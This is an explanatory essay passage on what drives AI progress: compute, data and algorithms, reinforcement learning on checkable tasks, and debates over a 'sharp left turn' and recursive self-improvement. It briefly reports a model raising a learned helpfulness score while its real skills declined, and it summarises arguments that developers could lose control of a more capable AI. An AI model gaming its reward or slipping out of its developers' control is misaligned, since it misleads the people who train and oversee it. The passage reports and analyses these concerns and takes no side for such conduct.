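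Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. But such figures usually exclude the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation also helps more with catching up to the best existing model than with building a better one.

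Gundlach and colleagues could not measure the effect of better data in their experiments, because they trained all their networks on the same collection of web pages and tested only how well the networks predicted more of it. They rely instead on published comparisons, in which most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of each other. Another set of small experiments, which paired model designs and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, found a larger effect from data. Judged by scores on question-answering tests, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Data quality may matter less for large models, though, because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

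One example of how the causes might combine is nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. It costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for more efficient use of the chips and 8 for better data. The split is a guess, and its author says they have no experience training language models.

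Millidge sees signs that new algorithms have recently begun to matter more, partly because reinforcement learning now works well on language models. But he adds that this success also depended on data, since a model has to be fairly good before it can learn anything by trial and error.

### Dividing the growth

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. It attributes 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to training compute. In its data, the compute of the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by the whole industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient.

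The 5,000-fold increase looks too large. It is measured from Llama 2, which took about 8 × 10²³ operations to train, but GPT-4 was already available and had taken about 24 times as many. A 5,000-fold increase over Llama 2 would also be eight times the estimated compute for Grok 4, which came out after the period the data cover. Even if compute had grown only 500-fold, it would account for about three-quarters of the combined growth from these two sources.

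Among smaller models, software mattered much more. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues also found that two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, so an average rate of software progress hides much variation.

Estimates of compute's share depend mostly on how fast software improves. If training compute grows fivefold each year, it accounts for 70 per cent of the growth in effective compute when software efficiency doubles each year, 41 per cent when efficiency rises tenfold (Epoch's best guess), and 29 per cent when it rises fiftyfold.

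The calculation also assumes that compute and software contribute independently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that their contributions can be multiplied only if software gains are the same at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the gains vary with scale. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM in small training runs and perhaps 350 times as efficient in large ones. Switching to Transformers therefore seems to bring an 8-fold gain if developers do it before adding compute, and a 350-fold gain if they do it afterward. They end up with the same model either way, so the difference, a factor of about 44, belongs to compute and software together.

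Some improvements are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and delays in the connections between them reduce the share of their capacity it can use from 60 to 40 per cent. If engineers then bring that share back to 60, the company may report a 1.5-fold gain from better software. But anyone who counts the new chips at 60 per cent has already included that gain under compute.

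Compute is the easiest of the three contributions to measure, and most studies of pre-training attribute at least half of the progress to it. Data and algorithms are harder to separate from each other, because the usual methods show that a model needed less compute but not why. Compute also can't explain all of the recent progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely reason than algorithms that help only at large scale.

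## Training toward a measurable goal

More computing power improves a model only if training can turn it into better answers. Training does this by adjusting the network to improve its score on a task, such as how well it predicts the next token or whether a program it writes passes a test. Human culture rarely has a single score to improve, which may be another reason it changed more slowly.

### One step of gradient descent

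Suppose that a network with two weights has to predict the price of a bag of fruit. It multiplies the number of apples by w₁ and the number of pears by w₂, then adds the results. A bag with two apples and one pear costs 8 coins. If both weights start at zero, the network predicts 0, and the squared error L is 64. Calculus gives the effect of a small change in each weight:

∂L/∂w₁ = −2 · 2 · (8 − 0) = −32

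∂L/∂w₂ = −2 · 1 · (8 − 0) = −16

Both numbers are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. Changing the first weight has twice the effect because the bag holds two apples. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 1.6 and 0.8, the prediction rises to 4 and the error falls to 16. After another step, the prediction is 6 and the error is 4. Training on this bag alone would end with weights of 3.2 and 1.6, which fit the bag but aren't the real prices. With a second bag of one apple and two pears for 7 coins, the only prices that fit both bags are 3 coins for an apple and 2 for a pear.

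In a large network, the training program calculates which way to change every weight to reduce the error in a single pass, which takes only about twice as many operations as running the network. Testing the weights one at a time would require running a network with 100 billion weights 100 billion times. A small random change to all the weights has about an even chance of reducing the error, but when it does, the reduction in a network of this size is typically about 300,000 times smaller than from an equally large step in the calculated direction.

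### How evolution and culture find improvements

Genetic evolution is closer to the random method. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, and selection keeps the useful ones. Genes also pass only from parents to children, so even a very useful mutation needs many generations to spread. Evolution does have two advantages over gradient descent. It needs no formula for success, and it tests many mutations at once across a large population.

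Culture is less blind than biological evolution because of what Perreault describes as "guided variation", in which people change what they have learned and pass on the changed version. A potter whose pots keep cracking can make the next ones thicker and teach apprentices to do the same. People also learn from neighbours and strangers, so a good idea can spread quickly through a population.

But people often have reasons not to change. Perreault mentions that groups may punish people who break their norms, and that people tend to conform and keep customs that mark them as members of their group. For nearly 700 years, smiths followed essentially the same steps to make Japanese swords, though perhaps the method was already good enough.

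People often copy whoever is successful or prestigious. This saves a lot of trial and error, but the learner can't tell which habits caused the success. Someone who copies a great hunter may adopt his useless lucky charms along with his way of making arrows. Prestige can also outweigh evidence, as it did with the Go move that Go Seigen criticised.

Even a careful experimenter may get little useful feedback. Suppose a new way of planting raises the harvest by 5 per cent, while the weather typically moves it up or down by 20 per cent from year to year. A farmer would need about 128 harvests with each method before the difference was twice its standard error, the typical size of the random error. Planting both ways side by side in the same year would help a lot, since both plots would get the same weather. Feedback in AI training is also noisy, but training can average over millions of examples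 within hours.

Societies also want many things. Farmers may want a grain that yields well, tastes good, keeps through the winter and needs little work in the busiest weeks. A change that improves one can make another worse, and people disagree about which matters most. Training avoids such arguments by reducing everything to one number, though developers still have to choose that number.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

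A network trained to predict text gets feedback on every token. When it is trained by reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem, the only feedback may be whether the final answer is right. This is at most one bit of information, even if the full response is 30,000 tokens long. Reinforcement learning is therefore a slow way to learn facts, but it can reward a good method that nobody has written down.

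Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tested how far this could go. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model had to write out its reasoning and then an answer, but the researchers gave it no examples of good reasoning. A program checked whether the answer was correct and in the required format. The researchers called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

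For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training program compared their rewards r:

A = (r − average of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes an answer more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about 1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

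The process took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million answers. It ran on 512 chips for just over eight days. At $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $202,000, not counting pre-training.

The table shows percentage scores before and after this training. The last column is for DeepSeek-R1, which Guo and colleagues later trained from the same base model with examples of readable reasoning and a wider range of tasks.

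| Test | V3-Base | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics competition) | 15.6 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 64.4 | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| SimpleQA (little-known facts) | 20.1 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 58.6 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives R1-Zero's score as 71.0 per cent, the figure DeepSeek first reported. By either figure, the model improved much more in mathematics than in the other subjects. It became worse at following instructions, which the reward hardly covered, and often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning.

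During training, R1-Zero's answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Guo and colleagues describe an "aha moment" in which the model stopped and reconsidered its approach. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote such passages before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion weights, did not improve meaningfully on AIME with this kind of training. The method apparently needs a base model that already produces some good attempts.

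### Does it add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this kind of training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

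pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a pass@1 (the chance of success in one attempt) of 1 per cent, but a pass@256 (the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts) of 92 per cent. Training can therefore raise one measure and lower the other, as in the invented example below with two problems.

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
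|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of the problems. The base models also gave high probabilities to the solutions that the trained models wrote, so they could already produce these solutions before the training.

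By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's solutions expanded the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and suggest that better exploration or longer training might give different results.

Several replies argue that pass@256 is a misleading test of whether a model has learned anything new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so hurt its performance on other problems. In the paper's experiments, continuing training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the problems raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2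 to 70.6.

Training only on problems the model had not solved in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. This training scored wrong answers as −1, so the model could learn from an unsolved problem by making its mistakes less likely. Ordinary training also enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, although it lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model could solve. But a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time, so some of these abilities may have been rare rather than absent.

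Other experiments suggest that the result depends on what the model can already do. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the problems were difficult but within reach. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models already trained on examples of two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that had the separate skills but no such training didn't improve. Models in *OMEGA* (2025) often scored above 69 per cent on mathematical skills they had practised, but stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

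A teacher can help a model with problems beyond its reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that gives a model guidance on such problems, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved in three model families. The new ideas came from the teacher, so this is partly another case of learning from existing knowledge.

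*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), is the latest attempt to reconcile the findings. They first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits far more common than others, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Practice on the rare digits at first increased the range of digits the network could recognise. With longer training, the network began to forget the common digits and the range shrank again. The range did not shrink in a network that started from random weights.

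Nguyen and colleagues found a similar conflict in language models. Practice on hard problems extended what the models could solve, but long practice made them worse at easy ones. On this account, forgetting hides the gains in subjects the model already knows well, such as ordinary mathematics. In an unfamiliar subject the model has less to forget, so its new abilities are easier to see.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues' view for arithmetic. It concludes that training changes which answers the model gives but not how the network represents its reasoning errors. According to the overview *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), long training has extended models' abilities on some difficult programming tasks but plateaued on others.

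The two sides disagree partly about degree. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in principle no correct solution is new to it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out the right answer. The important difference is between problems the base model would solve in a few hundred attempts and problems that would take more attempts than anyone could ever run. Reinforcement learning clearly helps with the first kind, but the evidence for the second is mixed. Most of these experiments used small models and much less training than the largest companies can afford. AlphaGo Zero started with no abilities, so reinforcement learning can create them in a game where every match has a winner.

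Greater reliability could explain a large rise in time horizons even without new abilities. If a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it finishes the task about 1 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes 82 per cent of the time. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is probably smaller.

### Where success is easy to score

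If measurable goals explain much of the speed, AI should improve fastest where a program can check the result quickly. DeepSeek's models fit this prediction. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same base model, but R1 had far more reinforcement learning on checkable problems. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 39.2 for V3, and did better than 96 per cent of human participants in programming contests, compared with 59 for V3. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real problems in software projects, the score rose only from 42.0 to 49.2 per cent. Guo and colleagues explain that they had used little reinforcement learning on such repairs because checking them takes a long time.

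Microchips and genome sequencing, where engineers could also concentrate on one number, fit the same pattern.

METR's tests only partly support the prediction. In 2025 METR rated its tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as mistakes that can't be undone or a situation that changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but their success rate rose about as fast on these as on the tidier ones. Messiness therefore seems to lower performance more than it slows improvement. However, METR's tasks had only about 3 of the 16 features on average, and many ordinary jobs have more.

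The choice of success rate matters more in messy work too. METR's formula gives the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time as

t = h · 4^(−1/β)

where h is the 50 per cent horizon. METR found in 2025 that the 80 per cent horizon was about five times shorter, which corresponds to a β of 0.86, and that the two grew at similar rates. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80 per cent horizon of about 3 hours. At 95 per cent, the formula gives only half an hour, though this stretches the curve well beyond what METR's data can confirm.

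A success rate of 50 per cent can be good enough when a program checks the result. The user can run the model five times and keep an answer that passes, although repeated attempts often fail in the same way. Without a check, someone has to read all five answers and may not recognise the right one. This makes checkable work easier to hand over to AI, as well as easier to train for.

A field study of software developers illustrates the difference between output and value. According to an MIT Sloan article from September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. A computer can check whether code runs, but not whether anybody wants the program. People may need more time to discover the new software, so the study doesn't prove the extra work was worthless.

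### When tests become targets

A score can also rise without the improvement it was meant to measure. Guo and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to write more helpful answers. No simple rule can check helpfulness, so a second network, trained on DeepSeek-V3's judgments, scored the answers. During training, the model's helpfulness score rose while its results in programming contests got worse. In training the final version of R1, they used this kind of score only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

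Public benchmarks have a similar problem, because developers choose data and methods that raise their scores. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and concluded that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can make their scores too high. OpenAI also examined 138 of the test's 500 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59 per cent of those 138 had faulty checks that reject correct solutions, which makes scores too low. Because the errors go in both directions and may have changed as newer models saw more of the test, nobody can find the true level by subtracting a fixed amount.

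Epoch AI warns that fitting models to tests probably makes progress look faster than it is, but doesn't think the effect is very large, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

Testing a model on new problems can show how much of its skill carries over from training. Guo and colleagues tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model was trained. The table gives percentage scores on both years' competitions.

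| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 75 |
| OpenAI o1 | 79 | 80 |

V3's score fell by almost half, perhaps because it had seen problems similar to the older ones or because the new ones were harder. R1 lost only about 5 points, so most of its advantage can't have come from memorising the 2024 competition. The Erdős problems are even better evidence, because they had no published solutions to memorise.

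But these are still mathematics problems with answers a program can check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than training on finished solutions did. But the reasoning that models learned this way helped much less with general questions. Progress in checkable subjects carries over to other work, but probably too weakly for mathematics scores to predict how fast AI will improve at management or medicine.

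## Whether the human case predicts a further jump in AI

Human abilities grew slowly for most of the past and then very quickly, without any large change in the brain. Some AI researchers think this makes a similar leap in AI likely. Others reply that humans sped up for reasons that don't apply to AI.

### The argument from evolution

The best-known version of the argument comes from *A central AI alignment problem*, a 2022 essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. According to *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, the essay elaborates on a point that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had also raised.

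Natural selection shaped apes to find food, avoid predators and raise young, yet their descendants reached the moon without being selected for skill at building rockets. Humans now fly much faster and higher than other animals, and with much heavier loads. Soares points out that all these measures rose sharply after our species appeared. He expects that AI training will at some point produce a system whose skills extend just as far beyond what it practised, to subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this moment a "sharp left turn".

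Soares thinks a further jump in AI abilities is likely because many different tasks teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately. He thinks nothing comparable pulls a system's goals toward what its developers want. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people invented contraception once they were clever enough. He therefore fears that developers will lose control of an AI just as its abilities jump.

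People who use this argument often describe evolution as a slow process that built a fast learner, the brain. Evolution adjusts genes once per generation, while a brain learns continually. They compare AI training to evolution and suggest that the trained network might contain a learner much faster than the training itself. Soares's argument doesn't require the AI to redesign itself, since humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

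One objection is that somebody will build a slightly worse AI first, which would warn everyone else. Defenders of the argument answer that evolution also produced a slightly worse human first, *Homo erectus*, about 2 million years ago. Life is about 3.8 billion years old, and AI research is about 70 years old. If AI research followed the same proportions, the equivalent of *Homo erectus* would come only about two weeks before the equivalent of modern humans. But this estimate depends on the starting point. Counting from the first primates, about 65 million years ago, gives about two years of warning.

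Soares lists several other replies he expects, such as that humans owe their success to culture, but he doesn't try to answer them. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify the levels in advance. Since he wrote, AI has improved greatly, and Epoch's index has risen fairly steadily. This is only weak evidence against a sudden leap, because he expects the leap at a level of general ability that today's systems may not have reached.

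### Pope's objection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that humans made their leap by overcoming a problem that AI training never had. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Only the genes carry information to the next generation, and they change very slowly. Humans found a way to pass on part of what they had learned, so their knowledge could build up.

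Pope estimates the waste by assuming that a brain makes two small updates per second. Over a 20-year generation, this comes to about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes only one. If one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters lasting culture, about 120,000 updates survive per generation. Culture would then advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

The figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows what share of learning survives. If one part in 10 million did, the advantage would be only about 120-fold. The figure is also calculated as if one brain update were worth one step of evolution, although Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better. The artefacts Perreault studied changed only 1.5 to 6 times as fast as animals' bodies, though the size of an arrowhead is a poor measure of how much its maker knows. Pope's argument only requires the advantage to be very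 large, and the history of the past few thousand years supports that.

AI developers train one large network and keep the result. The equivalent of how evolution produced brains would be to let millions of networks learn for billions of steps, delete them all and then make one small change to the design. Experiments along the way can use several times as much computing power as the final training run, but researchers keep what they learn from them, and the imbalance is tiny next to the billion to one that Pope estimates for brains. Developers often train new models from scratch, but this wastes relatively little because, as Pope points out, each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If every model took five times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only a quarter as much as the latest. Recovering all that work would therefore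 bring a gain of at most about 25 per cent, compared with a factor of 100,000 for humans.

Researchers have tried giving AI a fast learner inside a slower outer process. One method Pope cites used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner process as in the outer one. Researchers later removed almost all of the inner process and got about the same performance. Pope concludes that nobody has a good reason to build AI in the way that would reproduce the human leap. If he is right about what caused that leap, human history is not evidence for a sudden jump in AI.

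### How well the human leap is understood

Pope's essay won a first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Jan Kulveit's response, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes Pope's account of evolution. Many animals pass on more than genes. The young imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams that later generations use. In monkeys, about 10 per cent of the neurons in two brain regions respond both when the animal makes a hand movement and when it sees another make the same one. Kulveit thinks such neurons could let animals pass on a great deal of behaviour. If apes already had a way to learn from their parents, it is odd that they went so long without using such a large advantage.

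Kulveit suggests that our ancestors may have lacked a particular discovery rather than the ability to copy. He imagines a short magic spell that makes anyone who repeats it much more likely to survive. People might have been able to learn the spell long before anybody found it, so progress would have been sudden once somebody did. Language, fire or better cooperation could have been such a discovery. He also warns against inferring our ancestors' abilities from those of modern humans. Children today are very good at learning from others, but that may be the result of thousands of generations of living with culture.

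A commenter on Kulveit's post objects that none of the animals' methods can pass on much general knowledge without language. A young monkey can learn a movement by watching, but it can't learn that way where its grandmother found water in a drought. This is a strong reply to the examples, though it doesn't explain how language arose or whether it arose suddenly. Kulveit is sceptical of strong conclusions in either direction. If we don't know what caused the human leap, we can't tell whether AI lacks that cause, as Pope argues, or has it, as Soares argues.

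Kulveit also doubts that AI training has so little waste. Deployed models lose most of what they work out in a conversation, much as an animal's learning disappears when it dies. Better continual learning could bring the kind of gain that Pope attributes to culture. The gain would probably be smaller, because companies can already save notes and train new models on records of old models' work.

Another commenter doubts that our species made a leap when it first appeared. Early *Homo sapiens* competed somewhat better than other humans but lived in much the same way. The commenter thinks farming, which people in six regions took up independently, is a better candidate, and that industry brought a far more obvious change. People's brains hardly changed in the meantime. On this view, human history contains several accelerations, as in Hanson's growth modes, and they came from changes in how people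 lived and worked together. That makes it a poor precedent for a leap inside a single training run, but a better one for a leap after AI systems start to work together in new ways.

Some writers on AI forecasting think cumulative culture makes a jump in AI more plausible. They cite simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, in which bigger brains and growing knowledge reinforced each other only under a narrow range of conditions. A species can go a very long time without meeting those conditions and then take off. AI might also take off once systems learn well enough on their own to benefit from learning from each other.

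The main weakness of this idea is that the threshold in the simulations exists because big brains are a serious disadvantage unless there is enough to learn from others. An AI developer can pay for a larger network, and language models have learned from people's knowledge from the start. The change from no cumulative culture to some can also happen only once. A new AI joins a civilization that already accumulates knowledge, so if it were only slightly better at this than people, it would speed up progress without getting far ahead of everyone else. But AI might be much better at it than people, since it can copy itself and doesn't have to grow old.

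### How AI could speed up its own progress

Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly in other ways. AI systems could gather the data they need to learn new skills, or do AI research and help build their successors. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, because neither would suddenly make learning thousands of times faster.

Most of the debate is about AI research, where a better AI finds better training methods, which produce an even better AI. But a loop like this can die out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the photocopier. Xerox's engineers could work slightly faster once they had one, which presumably helped them design the next model, but the effect was far too small to sustain itself.

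Whether AI's loop keeps going depends on how hard further improvements are to find. Economists who study this often use a number called r, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, the number of chips stays the same, and software that is twice as efficient lets the chips do twice as much research. Each doubling of the software then takes

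2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. The top of the fraction is how much more work the next doubling needs, and the bottom is how much faster the researchers now work.

If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the last, but the AI works twice as fast, so it finishes in 71 per cent of the time. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next four would take about 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much work as the last and the AI works only twice as fast, so the next four take 2, 4, 8 and 16 years. AI improves itself in all three cases, but progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

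With an r of 2, the formula also gives infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. That can't happen, because software efficiency must have a limit, and r would fall as software approached it.

### Estimates of r

If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the number of people working at leading AI companies has roughly doubled or tripled each year, and that the number of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold each year. The paper assumes that research effort as a whole has tripled each year. The table combines this assumption with several estimates of software progress to show how the time per doubling would change if AI did all the research.

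| Estimate of software progress | Gain per year | r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 15 per cent longer |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.0 | the same |
| Eth and Davidson | 4-fold | 1.3 | 13 per cent shorter |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2.1 | 30 per cent shorter |

The first row applies only to the largest training runs. For small ones, Cunningham and colleagues put the gain at 1.5-fold per year. The third row uses an estimate from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) that software efficiency doubles about every six months. Eth and Davidson compare this growth with growth in the research workforce and conclude that r is probably above 1. In that case, AI that could do all of a company's AI research might produce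 far more capable systems within months, even without new chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that such a loop would accelerate. The table suggests that it is hard to be more confident because some published estimates of software progress put r above 1 and others put it below.

### A jump without a feedback loop

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that research could speed up suddenly even if the loop died out. They estimate that companies could run about 25 times as many AI researchers of a given ability each year as the year before, because running a model becomes about 10 times cheaper and the available computing power grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year.

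Suppose AI does 1 per cent as much research as people do. A year later it does 25 per cent as much, and a year after that more than six times as much. Total research effort grows by about a quarter in the first year and almost sixfold in the second. People watching only the total would see a jump, even though AI's contribution grew at the same rate in both years.

The 25-fold rate may be too high. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention in a footnote that halving the cost of running a model takes four times as much effective training compute, which they estimate grows tenfold a year. By that rule, the number of AI researchers would grow only about 8-fold a year, though the price of a given level of performance had been falling about tenfold a year. They also expect growth to slow as developers run short of power and chips. Over the next decade, they project average growth of about 12-fold a year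 without a feedback loop and 40-fold with one.

They think AI has a lot of room to improve, because language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people. But that figure compares an estimate for a human life with a hypothetical future training run of 10²⁹ operations. Grok 4's training used only about 800 times as much computing as 20 years of a brain at Carlsmith's central estimate. Even with this smaller gap, efficiency could double nearly ten times before AI matched a brain, and software could perhaps go beyond that.

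MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more research effort to speed up progress most in mathematics and computer science, and less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

AI doesn't yet do all AI research, so r alone can't show whether AI progress is speeding itself up. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three numbers: r, the percentage by which research effort rises for each 1% rise in AI capability, and the percentage by which capability rises for each 1% improvement in software. If the product is above 1, they call the acceleration self-sustaining, because progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips.

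One estimate uses an r of 1 and measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15 per cent.

So far the effect seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers faster, and one influential experiment found that it slowed them down. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive.

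The true effect is probably below 9 per cent, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research as a whole, which also depends on chips and experiments. However, 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest points may have added more than the first.

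The threshold also depends on r. With Epoch AI's best guess for software progress, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold only about 7 per cent per point, so a fourfold gain would be enough. A twofold gain, with an effect of about 4 per cent per point, would still leave the loop too weak. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is probably not yet self-sustaining but could become so in the near future. That seems reasonable, though their data could fit almost any date.

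They also consider a slower loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. This loop could add to the first one, but data centres take time to build. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

### The need for experiments

The main objection to a rapid feedback loop is that AI researchers need computing power as well as ideas, because they have to train networks to test those ideas. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model.

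In the past, companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. If they mattered equally, doubling only the researchers would raise research effort by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, and the loop would be half as strong with a fixed number of chips. An r of 1.3 would then count as only 0.65, so progress would fade, and an r of 2.1 would count as 1.05, barely enough to sustain the loop. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

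Eth and Davidson describe ways around this limit. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Training a new model takes months, but developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. A method that is four times as efficient can train a model as good as the last one in a quarter of the time. But developers can't also use that gain to improve the model, so they would have to choose between speed and quality at every step.

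Small experiments may also miss improvements that help only at large scale, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of past progress to such improvements. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their companies kept buying more chips. If chips became scarce, people or AI systems might look for methods that work well in smaller runs and find many that nobody has had a reason to look for.

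Another limit is that AI may speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them 10 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. If AI makes it 100 times as efficient, training as a whole still becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stop until AI learned to improve the other half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider such spurts likely.

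An experiment by METR suggests that AI agents run out of easy improvements. The agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people have also competed. They found the first improvements cheaply, but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People needed about $2,500 of work for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about what other systems could do.

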